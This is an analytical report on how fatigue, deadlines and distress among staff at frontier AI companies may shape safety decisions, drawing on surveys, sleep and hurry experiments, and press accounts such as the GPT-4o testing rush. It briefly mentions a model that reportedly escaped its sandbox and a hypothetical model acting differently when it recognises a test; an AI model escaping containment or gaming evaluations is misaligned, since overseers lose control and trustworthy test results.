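# Psychological pressures on the people building frontier AI, and their effect on safety decisions

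## Safety decisions in AI companies and the evidence on the people who make them

Frontier AI companies train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff decide how long to test a new model, whether to release it, what to tell the public about its dangers and when to stop. Many work long hours and compete with other companies for a great deal of money, and some fear that the technology could end in catastrophe. It is harder to determine whether these conditions change people's decisions than whether they make people unhappy.

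Researchers and engineers build and train the models. Safety staff test them for dangerous abilities and design safeguards. Managers set the schedule and divide people and computing power between projects. The chief executive usually has the final or near-final say on a launch, and a board of directors oversees the chief executive. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that the company briefs on risks and consults about changes to its safety rules.

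### Who decides what

A safety decision is a choice that changes the risk from an AI system. Such choices begin well before the launch that outsiders see. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, the company sorts its precautions into three stages: research, internal deployment (when its own staff use the model) and external deployment. The main decisions are these:

- Whether to start or continue a training run. Under the September 2026 guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a team should produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, described who reviews it: the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. Each of them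 can veto the run.
- How long and how hard to test. Much of this falls to safety staff and their managers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's public framework for catastrophic risks, in-house experts carry out the risk assessments.
- Whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* the company announced in September 2026 that its Astra model was the first to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. Test scores inform such a finding without settling it. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* the company describes the finding as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".
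- Whether to release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. That committee has four members and can halt a release, according to Fortune (2025).
- Whether to pause. OpenAI's newer monitoring tools should alert safety, security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the staff cannot establish within a further 30 minutes that the alarm is false, Fortune (2026) reported, they must pause the run.
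- What to disclose. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and decides what to black out. OpenAI investigates safety incidents and works out which ones it must report to the authorities.
- How much to spend on safety. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, a figure from The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.
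- Whether to change the rules. Anthropic's board approves changes that the chief executive and a senior safety official propose. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported, so parts of the release procedure above may have changed.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy gives a fairly complete account of one such process. Specialists draft a Risk Report on what the models can do, what safeguards exist and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is good enough and on what the company trains or deploys next. The board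 and the Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards.

The policy makes an exception when a major part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' models impose much of the risk anyway. The board and the Trust must then approve the report themselves. The research organisation GovAI noted in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the reports also let Anthropic signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

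One person's state of mind can affect a decision more or less depending on how many people must agree to it. With three leaders at OpenAI each able to veto a training run, an exhausted or over-eager one cannot push it through alone, though a frightened one can stop it. This protection is weaker if all three have recently been under the same strain. People without a vote also influence decisions. Those who sign off on a model rely on summaries, so if an evaluator overlooks something odd in a test log, they may decide without knowing about it.

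Formal procedures also depend on what staff do when nobody is checking. Anthropic lets employees report breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. Whether anyone uses the channel depends on safety culture, the shared habits and expectations that determine whether people in an organisation notice, report and act on risks.

### From a situation to a decision

The argument that strain on AI developers makes AI more dangerous has three steps. First, a situation creates a psychological pressure, a state such as fear, fatigue or concern for status that can change a person's judgement even when the facts and incentives stay the same. Second, the pressure changes what the person notices or how they weigh it. Third, the changed judgement alters a safety decision.

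Suppose a company announces a launch date and the evaluation team works nights for three weeks to meet it. One member, reading transcripts at two in the morning, sees the model behave differently when it appears to recognise a test, and attributes this to a software fault. The team leaves the behaviour out of its report, and the company's leaders approve a release they would otherwise have delayed.

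The chain can break at any step. Some people find a hard deadline exhilarating. A tired evaluator with a good checklist may still catch the anomaly, and if not, a colleague reading the same transcripts in the morning may. Or the leadership may learn of the anomaly, worry about it, and release the model for reasons unrelated to fatigue. Evidence for one step is therefore weak evidence for the next. A survey in which half of a company's staff reported exhaustion would support only the first step.

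Psychological pressure may make a decision safer or more dangerous. Fear may lead someone to insist on another month of testing, but it may also lead the same person to hurry if they fear a rival.

Motivated reasoning, in which a person weighs evidence to favour a conclusion they want to be true, can shift judgement even when that person is paying full attention. A researcher who has spent two years on a model may accept a reassuring test result immediately but ask for three replications of an alarming one. Asking for replications looks like good scientific practice, and the researcher may sincerely believe that it is.

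### Pressure and incentive

An incentive is a reward or penalty that would move even a calm and unbiased decision-maker. A manager who cuts safety testing from four weeks to two because a bonus depends on shipping by the end of the quarter is responding to an incentive, and may understand the risk perfectly well. If there is no bonus, but the manager has slept badly for a month, skims the interim results and misses the warning sign that would have justified the other two weeks, the cause is a psychological pressure. The test is whether a rested and unbiased person in the same job, with the same information and pay, would also have cut the testing. If so, the decision doesn't need a psychological explanation.

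An outsider can rarely tell whether money or psychological pressure led a manager to settle for a short safety test, because either would leave the same record, a two-week test and a memo explaining why two weeks were enough. The two causes also tend to occur together, since the launch that carries the bonus also keeps people up at night. Money can also work through motivated reasoning. A manager who stands to earn a bonus has a reason to want the model to be safe, may therefore see the evidence as better than it is, and can truthfully report never having thought about the bonus.

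In an October 2024 review of the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. It wrote that the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation, meaning the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. It then lengthened the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". It also admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and counting the best attempt, though it judged the risk to be minimal. The company therefore thought that a tight deadline could make testing worse, but its account is compatible with several explanations of why. Tired staff may cut corners, or managers may have had more profitable work for those staff to do. Three months may also be too short even for rested and well-rewarded staff,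 in which case the problem would be a shortage of time rather than a pressure or an incentive.

The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one cause may not address the other. Changing a bonus scheme, for example, will not help a manager who is too tired to concentrate. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, as 卜 described them, include both kinds of remedy. Responsibility for safety counts in performance reviews, which changes the incentive. A colleague must also write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety argument, and the training team must answer it. That could catch an error whether it came from fatigue, wishful thinking or ignorance. Such measures are attractive when nobody can tell what caused an error.

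### What would show that a pressure changed a decision

Convincing evidence that psychological pressure changed a safety decision would have to include a record, made at the time, of what the decision-makers knew and chose. It would also have to show that the pressure came before the decision, because people who regret a choice often remember having been under strain. Most importantly, it would have to show that the same person, or someone similar, chose differently when facing similar facts and rewards without the pressure.

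Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models lasted two weeks, according to The Next Web. Anthropic said that it had no need to slow down. This difference is almost no evidence about the state of mind of either company's leaders, because they had different information. OpenAI's leaders had learned something new about their own systems from the escape, and even perfectly calm leaders might have paused because of it. Anthropic's leaders were looking at different models with a different record.

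Companies could produce better evidence about themselves by giving old test results to a rested team that does not know the original verdict, or by comparing evaluations from launch weeks with evaluations from quiet ones. Some of the necessary records may already exist. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to writing down why it accepts the remaining risk from a model, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. An investigator could later check whether those conditions already existed when the company accepted the risk. Anthropic's yearly outside review of its policy would not help with this, because it covers whether staff followed the procedure, not whether their conclusions were sound.

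### The kinds of evidence, ranked

Public evidence about AI companies mostly falls well short of that standard. The list below roughly ranks each kind of evidence by how much it can help show that a pressure changed a safety decision. The top two are close.

1. Court records. Lawsuits bring out emails, messages and notes that people wrote before they knew how things would turn out, and these tie named people to dated decisions. Testimony is weaker, since witnesses look back over years and usually have a side. The main weakness is selection: only quarrels bitter enough to reach a court leave such records, and each party's lawyers choose the passages that help them.
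2. Experiments in other fields. A researcher who assigns people at random to lose a night's sleep can show that the loss caused their mistakes, which nothing else on this list can do. But the participants are volunteers, often students, and their tasks tend to be short and to have known answers. Applying the result to a chief executive weighing a launch is an inference.
3. Surveys. These can show how common a state is, provided that the sample resembles the workforce. People decide for themselves whether to answer. Distressed employees may reply because the subject touches them, or may be too worn out to bother, so even the direction of the error is uncertain. Most surveys of wellbeing also contain no decisions.
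4. Resignation statements. The writers were inside and often give a reason for leaving. They are also the people who disagreed strongly enough to go and felt free to say so. Colleagues who stayed content, or left in silence, are missing, and a public letter tends to reduce a year of mixed motives to one.
5. Press interviews. Executives talk when it suits the company, anonymous sources often have a grievance, and the reporter picks the quotations. Accounts can conflict even on simple matters. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026; OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recorded.
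6. Coaches' accounts. A coach may hear what a leader tells nobody else, but confidentiality prevents anyone from checking it. The clients are people who sought help or accepted it, and the coach earns a living from the belief that such help works.

A detailed source from low on the list can be more useful than a vague one from the top. For example, a departing employee's account that names the meeting, the date and the test that managers dropped is better evidence than a court exhibit in which two founders are rude to each other. None of these sources supports diagnosing anyone. They record what people said, wrote or did, and someone who writes "I am terrified" in a message has reported a feeling and may be exaggerating it.

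Writers on this subject often combine two kinds of evidence. For example, they might cite a document showing that an exhausted team approved a model too early, and a laboratory study showing that exhaustion impairs judgement. Even if both are sound, they do not establish that exhaustion caused the early approval, because the team might have made the same decision when rested.

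## How common distress is among people working on AI risk

Much of the recent discussion of strain among people who work on AI risk is based on one small survey. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the website ClearerThinking.org, presented the results in 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises on careers aimed at large global problems. About 60 to 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some respondents quit partway through. The episode's host put the number of respondents at about 80 in a written summary (Rodriguez, 2026). Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

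Greenberg's team showed people a list of psychological challenges and asked which ones they faced. The median respondent chose six. The most common was trouble switching off after work, at 68 per cent, followed by imposter syndrome (a private fear of not being good enough for the job) at 60 per cent, burnout at 59, guilt at 56 and anxiety or worry about the work at 54. Of those surveyed, 52 per cent said their difficulties made them at least moderately less effective, and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving. But very few seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression.

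It is hard to tell from this how severe the typical respondent's distress was. Greenberg noted that the most common complaints are not necessarily the most severe, and that people use "burnout" to mean anything from a loss of motivation to feeling too stressed to function. Probably fewer than 59 per cent would meet a strict definition of burnout that requires lasting exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness together.

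The 52 per cent figure comes closest to measuring an effect on safety decisions, but it is based on people's own estimates of their productivity, and someone can get less work done without making worse decisions.

### Who answered, and who did not

Clearer Thinking had invited anyone who worked on "high-impact problems", such as existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster), AI safety, climate change, animal welfare, global health and nuclear safety. Community builders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, also took part. Some respondents may have worked at frontier AI companies, but the team did not draw its sample from those companies, and the headline percentages, including the 68 per cent, cover all respondents regardless of which problem they worked on. Commenters on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site,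 nevertheless soon treated the results as figures about AI safety workers.

The invitation was also open to people who had already left this kind of work. They had presumably considered leaving, so even a few of them would raise the 45 per cent figure.

Then there is sampling error, the chance difference between a random sample and the population it comes from. For a proportion p and n respondents, the usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Taking the 45 per cent who had considered cutting back or leaving:

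- With 60 respondents, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55/60), or about 13 percentage points. The true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 32 to 58 per cent.
- With 110 respondents, the margin falls to about 9 points, for a range of 36 to 54 per cent.

So even a random sample would leave it unclear whether a third of the field or more than half had thought about leaving. But Clearer Thinking posted an open link and announced that the survey was about psychological challenges, so respondents selected themselves and already knew the subject.

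A made-up example shows how much that could matter. Suppose the field has 1,000 people, of whom 250 have considered leaving. If 20 per cent of those 250 answer a survey but only 8 per cent of the other 750 do, it will have 50 respondents from the first group and 60 from the second. About 45 per cent of respondents will have considered leaving, although the true rate is 25 per cent. If people who had considered leaving were instead half as likely to answer as everyone else, a result of 45 per cent would imply a true rate of about 62 per cent. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would reduce the margin of sampling error to 3 points but would not reduce the bias.

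Researchers have already disputed how common distress is among graduate students. In 2018 a team recruited 2,279 students through social media and direct email, and concluded that graduate students were more than six times as likely as the general population to experience depression and anxiety, according to UT Health San Antonio's *A Mental Health Crisis Among Graduate Students*. Chemistry World's *Graduate student population experiencing mental health ‘crisis’* reported the underlying rates as 41 per cent for anxiety and 39 per cent for depression. Duffy, Thanhouser and Derry disputed the comparison with the general population in *A lack of evidence for six times more anxiety and depression*.

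*Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies of PhD students and found much lower rates, with 17 per cent having clinically significant symptoms of anxiety and 24 per cent having symptoms of depression. Most of the pooled studies used random or systematic sampling. When only the studies with a low risk of bias were kept, the estimate for anxiety fell to 12 per cent. Some of the gap between 41 and 17 per cent may come from different questionnaires and cut-off points, rather than from who chose to answer. But the gap is large, and Greenberg's team recruited more like the 2018 survey than like the better studies in the pool.

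Knowing a survey's response rate helps researchers estimate how much non-response could have skewed the results. Bolotnyy, Basilico and Barreira (2021), in *Graduate Student Mental Health*, surveyed economics PhD students at eight leading American departments and found that 24.8 per cent of respondents had moderate or severe symptoms of depression or anxiety. Because they knew that 45.1 per cent of the students had replied, they could estimate how low the true rate might be if non-respondents were healthier. Their conservative lower bounds still suggested more distress than in the general population. Researchers can't do this calculation for a survey shared through an open link, because they don't know how many people saw it and didn't respond.

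### Is the distress special to catastrophic risk?

Some therapists and coaches who work with people in AI risk think this group's distress is distinctive. In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* (2023), a psychotherapist described patterns "highly specific to this group" and argued that they arise because AI safety is not an ordinary field. Therapists whom Rodriguez interviewed for the podcast, who mostly treat people working on existential risk, described a chronic low-grade state of emergency in which people compulsively check the news and feel unable to stop working.

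*Knowing too much alone*, written by a coach in 2026, emphasizes isolation. A client who wants to talk about a frightening development may first have to spend most of a session explaining why AI systems might fail in that way, and friends tend to reply that somebody surely has it under control. The coach compares this isolation to that of climate scientists, whose distress grew as the evidence accumulated and few people around them could take it in.

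The coach acknowledged weaknesses in the argument. The coach had a professional interest in people taking the problem seriously, knew of no study of the question, and was generalizing from people who had already decided to talk to someone. Practitioners whose clients nearly all work on catastrophic risks also can't easily tell which complaints they would hear from people in other fields, such as chemistry.

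Kelly Bene, a commenter on the EA Forum from outside the field, suspected that a chemist would share most of them. Bene accepted that the burden of working on catastrophe explained part of the distress, but noted that this explanation also flatters the people who give it. Bene's more ordinary explanation was that AI safety has reproduced a familiar kind of workplace, with long hours, weak boundaries, competition for status, perfectionism and uncertain careers. To test this idea, Bene compared Greenberg's results with figures for early-career academics that an AI model had found. The table below gives part of the comparison.

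| Complaint | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble switching off | 68% | 78% of PhD students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of Australian PhD students had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 24% of doctoral researchers were severely lonely |
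| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Considered leaving | 45% (or cutting back) | 51% of postdoctoral researchers, over mental health |

The two columns mostly measure different things. Satinsky and colleagues' pooled estimates of anxiety and depression among academics count people who crossed a clinical threshold, whereas Greenberg's respondents only had to say that they felt anxious or hopeless. Very few of Greenberg's respondents seemed to have a clinical disorder, so their rate may even be lower than the academic one. But Satinsky and colleagues warned that screening questionnaires find about twice as many cases of depression as clinical interviews do, so the rates depend heavily on the method used.

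The last row looks like the closest match, but Nature polled more than 7,600 postdoctoral researchers in June and July 2020, during the pandemic, and described the sample as self-selecting. The gap between 45 and 51 per cent is also well within the sampling error of Greenberg's survey. The loneliness figure dates from the pandemic too. *Doctoral researchers’ mental health and PhD training satisfaction* (Naumann, Matyjek and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 222 doctoral researchers about their lives during a German lockdown.

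Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same table, arguing that academics face bad pay, a surplus of PhDs and a lack of secure jobs, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety are about as distressed without those burdens, the commenter reasoned, something else must be causing their distress, and catastrophic risk is the obvious explanation.

Kelly Bene answered that many people in AI safety do have insecure jobs. One estimate put the field at about 1,100 full-time posts in 2025, while organisers of training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only a few months. As Bene acknowledged, the numbers aren't directly comparable, because several people can hold the same fellowship place in turn during a year. Among 647 people who had completed such fellowships, about a fifth had done more than one. MATS,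 a training programme for AI safety researchers, recently accepted 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. Of 18 fellows it followed after a funded extension, about three were unemployed five months later.

This is a good answer for newcomers and independent researchers, but it does less to explain distress among established staff at frontier AI companies, who have salaried jobs and are often very well paid. The relevant comparison for them might be with staff at investment banks or successful start-ups, but neither side made it.

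A better test would compare people who work on catastrophic risk with people of the same age, education and type of job who do not. *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, a post on the same forum, reported no known comparison of this kind, even for effective altruists in general. In an earlier survey of 303 people, described in *EA mental health survey results and analysis*, respondents who were more involved in the movement had slightly better mental health, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that thinking about global disasters is not the main cause of distress, since one might then expect more involved respondents to have worse mental health. But the people most harmed by such thinking may have left before anyone surveyed them.

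Ordinary work pressures seem the better starting point for explaining this distress. The three most common complaints in Greenberg's survey are familiar in university laboratories, and early-career researchers cite short contracts, competition, isolation and feeling like an impostor as causes of poor mental health, according to *Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers*, a 2026 review. Guilt is the most likely exception. One of Greenberg's respondents wrote that because the need in the world is unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". But someone working on factory farming could just as well have written this, so such guilt may be a feature of morally urgent work in general.

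If the distress has ordinary causes, employers can use what other professions have learned about workload and job security, but if the causes are specific to work on AI risk, people may need therapists who already understand the field.

### Accounts from inside the industry

Frontier AI companies may well survey their own staff and so have better figures than outsiders, but employees and journalists tend to publish anecdotes. In June 2026 Fortune reported on loneliness among technology workers who increasingly rely on AI, and Fung, a leader at Anthropic, said that the company had adapted to the challenges. Fortune also cited complaints of low morale from Blind, a site where verified employees post anonymously about their workplaces. Much of that unhappiness was about layoffs, which had reached about 120,000 across the technology industry by that point in the year. Posts like these cannot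 show how common distress is at any one company.

Felix Hill, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a much more detailed account in his October 2024 essay, *200Bn Weights of Responsibility*. It begins at a friend's fortieth birthday party, where a small queue of guests formed to ask Hill about AI, the one subject he was trying to avoid. He could not escape it at home either, because the adverts during football matches mentioned it.

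Hill then described how work had changed since the release of ChatGPT. Competition between the large companies made research feel like fighting a war, a comparison he called genuine "if somewhat tenuous". Small changes in a model's performance could move share prices by billions of dollars, and scientists' training had not prepared them for that. Salaries had risen, but sudden wealth brought its own anxieties, particularly for those who were starting to enjoy the job less. Most progress came from making models larger, and experiments on the largest ones cost too much to repeat, so individual scientists struggled to find a useful role. They could no longer be sure of publishing their ideas, since even a minor trick might be a commercial secret. Established teams broke up overnight as trusted colleagues left for rival groups.

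Hill wrote the essay after a long period of serious illness, during which his mother died. He thought stress had probably contributed to the illness but did not say how much of that stress came from work. He said his employers had supported him continually. He hoped that a candid conversation about stress would help others in the field feel less alone.

Hill's list does not include fear that AI might cause a catastrophe. Nearly everything on it, including rivalry, money, secrecy and the loss of colleagues, could have troubled a scientist in another booming industry. This fits Kelly Bene's explanation better than the coach's. But Hill wrote as a research scientist, and someone on a safety team might have written a different list.

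## Long hours, deadlines and tired judgement

In August 2026, current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the BBC that major development pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026). A former technical employee of OpenAI, who left in 2025, had worked at least 70 hours most weeks and went in at weekends "just to catch up or make sure things aren't broken". They also described regular "crisis meetings" and "super cut-throat" performance reviews. Neither company responded to the BBC.

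Reports from the year before give a similar picture of the wider industry. Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #142*, wrote that weeks of more than 80 hours were becoming normal at AI start-ups. Some have adopted "996", a Chinese schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours, which China's top court declared illegal in 2021. Nolan (2025), in *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China's outlawed "996" schedule*, gave the example of Rilla, a start-up that told people in its job adverts not to apply unless working about 70 hours a week excited them. Rilla is not a frontier AI company. At Google, which is one, co-founder Sergey Brin advised staff working on the Gemini models in February 2025 to come in at least every weekday, and called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" for productivity.

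All of this evidence comes from interviews, adverts and advice, so it shows that such weeks happen but not how common they are. Nobody measured how much these people slept. A 90-hour week spread over seven days is almost 13 hours of work a day, which leaves about 11 for everything else. Someone with a short commute and no children could still sleep for eight of those. Whether a 90-hour week damages judgement probably depends a good deal on how people spend the other 78 hours.

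### Two people on what the work did to them

Nathan Lambert, who helps train the open Olmo models, gave one of the few accounts that connect overwork to the quality of technical judgement. In Interconnects' *Burning out*, Lambert compared training language models to rowing in a championship university team, where the margins are tiny and athletes treat rest as part of training. Lambert argued that overwork makes people take narrower and less creative approaches. Lambert's writing got worse as the burnout deepened, and "my ability to spot technical dead ends goes with it". This is one person's impression, and it concerns research rather than safety testing, but evaluators make a similar judgement when they decide whether a test has really measured anything.

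Lilian Weng, who co-founded the AI company Thinking Machines Lab with OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, resigned in late July 2026, calling it "a hard and sad decision" on X. She told colleagues in a note that "consistent stress and workload" had pushed the job "beyond what my health can sustain physically", according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*. She had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life. While the company hurried to finish Inkling, its first open-weight model, she tried to rest but felt guilty. She also wrote that she could no longer keep up the pace a start-up demands, according to IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026).

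Within two days OpenAI confirmed that it had rehired Weng to work on using AI to build better AI. This may be the calmer job Weng had wanted, although The Next Web doubted it. Weng had asked for something "more predictable" and "scoped", and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that Weng blamed the toll on being a co-founder. A researcher with one project, even an alarming one, may have an easier life than someone who must also raise money, hire and set strategy.

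Hieu Pham, who had worked at OpenAI and xAI, also left, citing severe burnout, according to Business Insider's *A former OpenAI and xAI staffer says he burned out*. The Next Web also counted the xAI co-founder Greg Yang as part of the same pattern, which seems a stretch because he stepped back after a diagnosis of Lyme disease, an infection.

Weng and Pham described how the work affected their health but did not describe any bad decisions they made. The Next Web observed that those who step back tend to rank just below the chief executive, while the chief executives mostly stay. So there is less public evidence of exhaustion among the people who make the final decision on a launch than among those who report to them.

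### What short nights do

The best-known experiment on chronic sleep loss took place in a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania (Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges, 2003, *Sleep debt*). Healthy adults spent eight hours in bed for three nights, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to 14 nights of four hours (13 people), six hours (13) or eight hours (9) in bed. Participants took a set of tests every two hours during the day, including a ten-minute task in which they responded to a signal as fast as they could. The researchers counted each response slower than half a second as a lapse.

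Lapses hardly increased in the eight-hour group over the two weeks, but they increased in the six-hour group and most of all in the four-hour group. A separate set of volunteers stayed awake for three nights. By the end of the two weeks, the six-hour group was doing about as badly on lapses and one test of working memory as people who had missed one whole night's sleep, and the four-hour group about as badly as people who had missed two, according to Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a summary for employers who plan shifts. On mental arithmetic, even the four-hour group did only as badly as people who had missed one night.

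Participants judged their own condition poorly. Their sleepiness ratings rose in the first few days and then barely moved, while their performance kept getting worse. Over the 14 nights the ratings rose by about one point on a standard scale, compared with more than two points for those who stayed awake for three nights. The four-hour and six-hour groups felt about equally sleepy, although the four-hour group performed worse. An evaluation team that relies on its members to say when they are too tired is therefore relying on a judgement that these participants made poorly. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by capping pilots' hours.

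These numbers may not apply directly to an AI company. The participants were between 21 and 38, only 6 of the 48 across both parts of the study were women, and nobody could have coffee. They had no work they cared about, and they differed a lot in how badly they coped. The two main experiments also found different patterns over time. Belenky and colleagues assigned 66 volunteers to three, five, seven or nine hours in bed a night for a week. According to Soon's summary, the speed of the five- and seven-hour groups fell and then seemed to level off, whereas the Pennsylvania volunteers kept getting worse. Three nights of eight hours in bed did not bring Belenky's five- and seven-hour groups back to normal. If the same is true of engineers, a free weekend after a launch may not be enough for them to recover before the next one.

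A more serious difficulty is that the experiment tested watching for a signal, which is a different task from judging a risk. *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*, a review of sleep research, reports that sleep loss harms alertness and attention more than working memory. A chief executive who weighs a launch after a bad night still knows the technology, can reread the report and can ask someone else. An evaluator reading hundreds of similar transcripts does work much more like the laboratory task. The experiment is therefore better evidence about testers than about the people who approve releases.

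### What hurry does

A rested person can also be in a hurry. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) studied the effect of hurry on students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk, either on jobs for seminary graduates or on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger. An assistant then sent the student to another building to record it. The assistant told some students that they were late, some that the people there were ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

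| What the assistant said | Students | Helped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few minutes to spare | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| Ready for you now | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| You are late | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The paper gives only the percentages and the total of 40 students, but only these group sizes fit its results. The groups are uneven because of a mistake in the random assignment. "Helped" includes students who walked on but told somebody about the man.

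Darley and Batson offered two explanations. In interviews afterwards, almost all the hurried students mentioned the man as someone who might have needed help, but many had not realised this as they passed, so they didn't recognise that they had a decision to make. Others seemed to have noticed but walked on, and arrived looking anxious. Darley and Batson thought these students felt torn because the assistant was relying on them to be on time.

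The study is famous partly because students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan walked past a man in need. Of those speaking on the parable, 53 per cent helped, against 29 per cent of those speaking on jobs. The difference was not statistically significant, but in a sample of 40 that is only weak evidence that the topic made no difference. A forum post, *Good Samaritans in experiments*, raises the question of whether the parable or the hurry had the bigger effect. The hurry result is larger but fragile. If one more of the ten late students had helped, a standard exact test comparing them with the other thirty would no longer have been significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

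Later work on a different task suggests caution about generalizing about time pressure. In a 2012 experiment, people playing an economic game gave more money to a common project when they had to decide quickly. Researchers repeated the experiment 21 times for a *Registered Replication Report* (2017). The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure* reports that time pressure had little or no effect once the researchers counted all participants, including those who had ignored the time limits. Giving money in a game is unlike noticing a stranger, so this does not refute Darley and Batson, but "hurry makes people behave worse" is too broad a claim to take from the literature. The narrower idea that people in a hurry can see a problem without registering it as one fits the interviews better and is more relevant to safety work.

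### What tired testers and hurried managers might miss

A tired evaluator could make mistakes in either direction, but the mistakes that make a model look safe are more likely to go uncorrected. If an evaluator wrongly marks a harmless answer as dangerous, the result holds up the launch, so somebody will probably look at it again. If the evaluator skims over a dangerous answer, the report has one fewer warning and nobody has a reason to recheck the answer.

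Fatigue could also weaken a test before there are any results to read. An evaluator who runs out of ideas after trying three ways to get a model to help with a cyberattack will record that the model failed. If Lambert is right that overwork narrows people's thinking, tired teams will tend to underestimate what models can do.

Much of the work of managing a release is deciding which of many small irregularities matter. Four days before the release date, an odd test result may look like one more item to clear. A manager who does see its significance may still feel obliged to keep the date because hundreds of colleagues have planned around it. Investigators of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster noted that key managers had slept very little before the launch, although they had also faced heavy pressure to keep to the schedule.

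All of this is inference, since none of the experiments involved AI evaluators. Software that doesn't get tired now does part of the testing, but a person still has to decide what it should test and what an unexpected score means.

### GPT-4o

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI staff worked very long hours on a short deadline to test GPT-4o, a model that could handle speech and images as well as text, before its release. The company launched it on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had fixed the date in advance, and that safety staff felt pressure to finish a new set of tests for catastrophic risks in about a week. According to the Post's sources, the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been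 stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the Post that the team had completed them, but not in the best way.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that, according to its sources, safety staff had nine days to do their work, worked 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. The model seemed safe enough to release, based on incomplete data. The sources said a later analysis found that it exceeded OpenAI's internal standards for persuasion, meaning the ability to change what people believe.

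A 20-hour day leaves at most four hours for sleep, which matches the harshest schedule in the Pennsylvania experiment, though for nine nights rather than the experiment's fourteen. The figure may describe only the worst days. Still, people working anything like these hours are unlikely to have been at their best, and double-checking is what would have caught a tired colleague's mistake.

It is much less clear that tiredness changed the outcome. Incomplete data would have misled a rested team too. The persuasion finding also might not have stopped the launch. In its safety report that August, OpenAI rated GPT-4o a borderline "medium" risk for persuasion and "low" in the other categories it tracked, and its rules at the time allowed it to release a model rated medium. If the Journal's sources meant this finding, a perfect test in May would probably have led to the same decision.

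Testing windows did not get longer straight away. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's o3 model before its planned release, whereas GPT-4's testers had had six months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That could well be true, but automation helps more with running existing tests quickly than with giving people time to investigate something strange.

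By late 2026, the number of days before launch had become a less useful measure of the time available for safety work. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines call for safety reviews during training, so some of the work should happen long before anyone announces a date. The company's training pause that August suggests that schedules can be delayed for a serious enough reason, and Anthropic had already given itself more time between evaluations. These changes don't show how much evaluators sleep in the last week before a launch.

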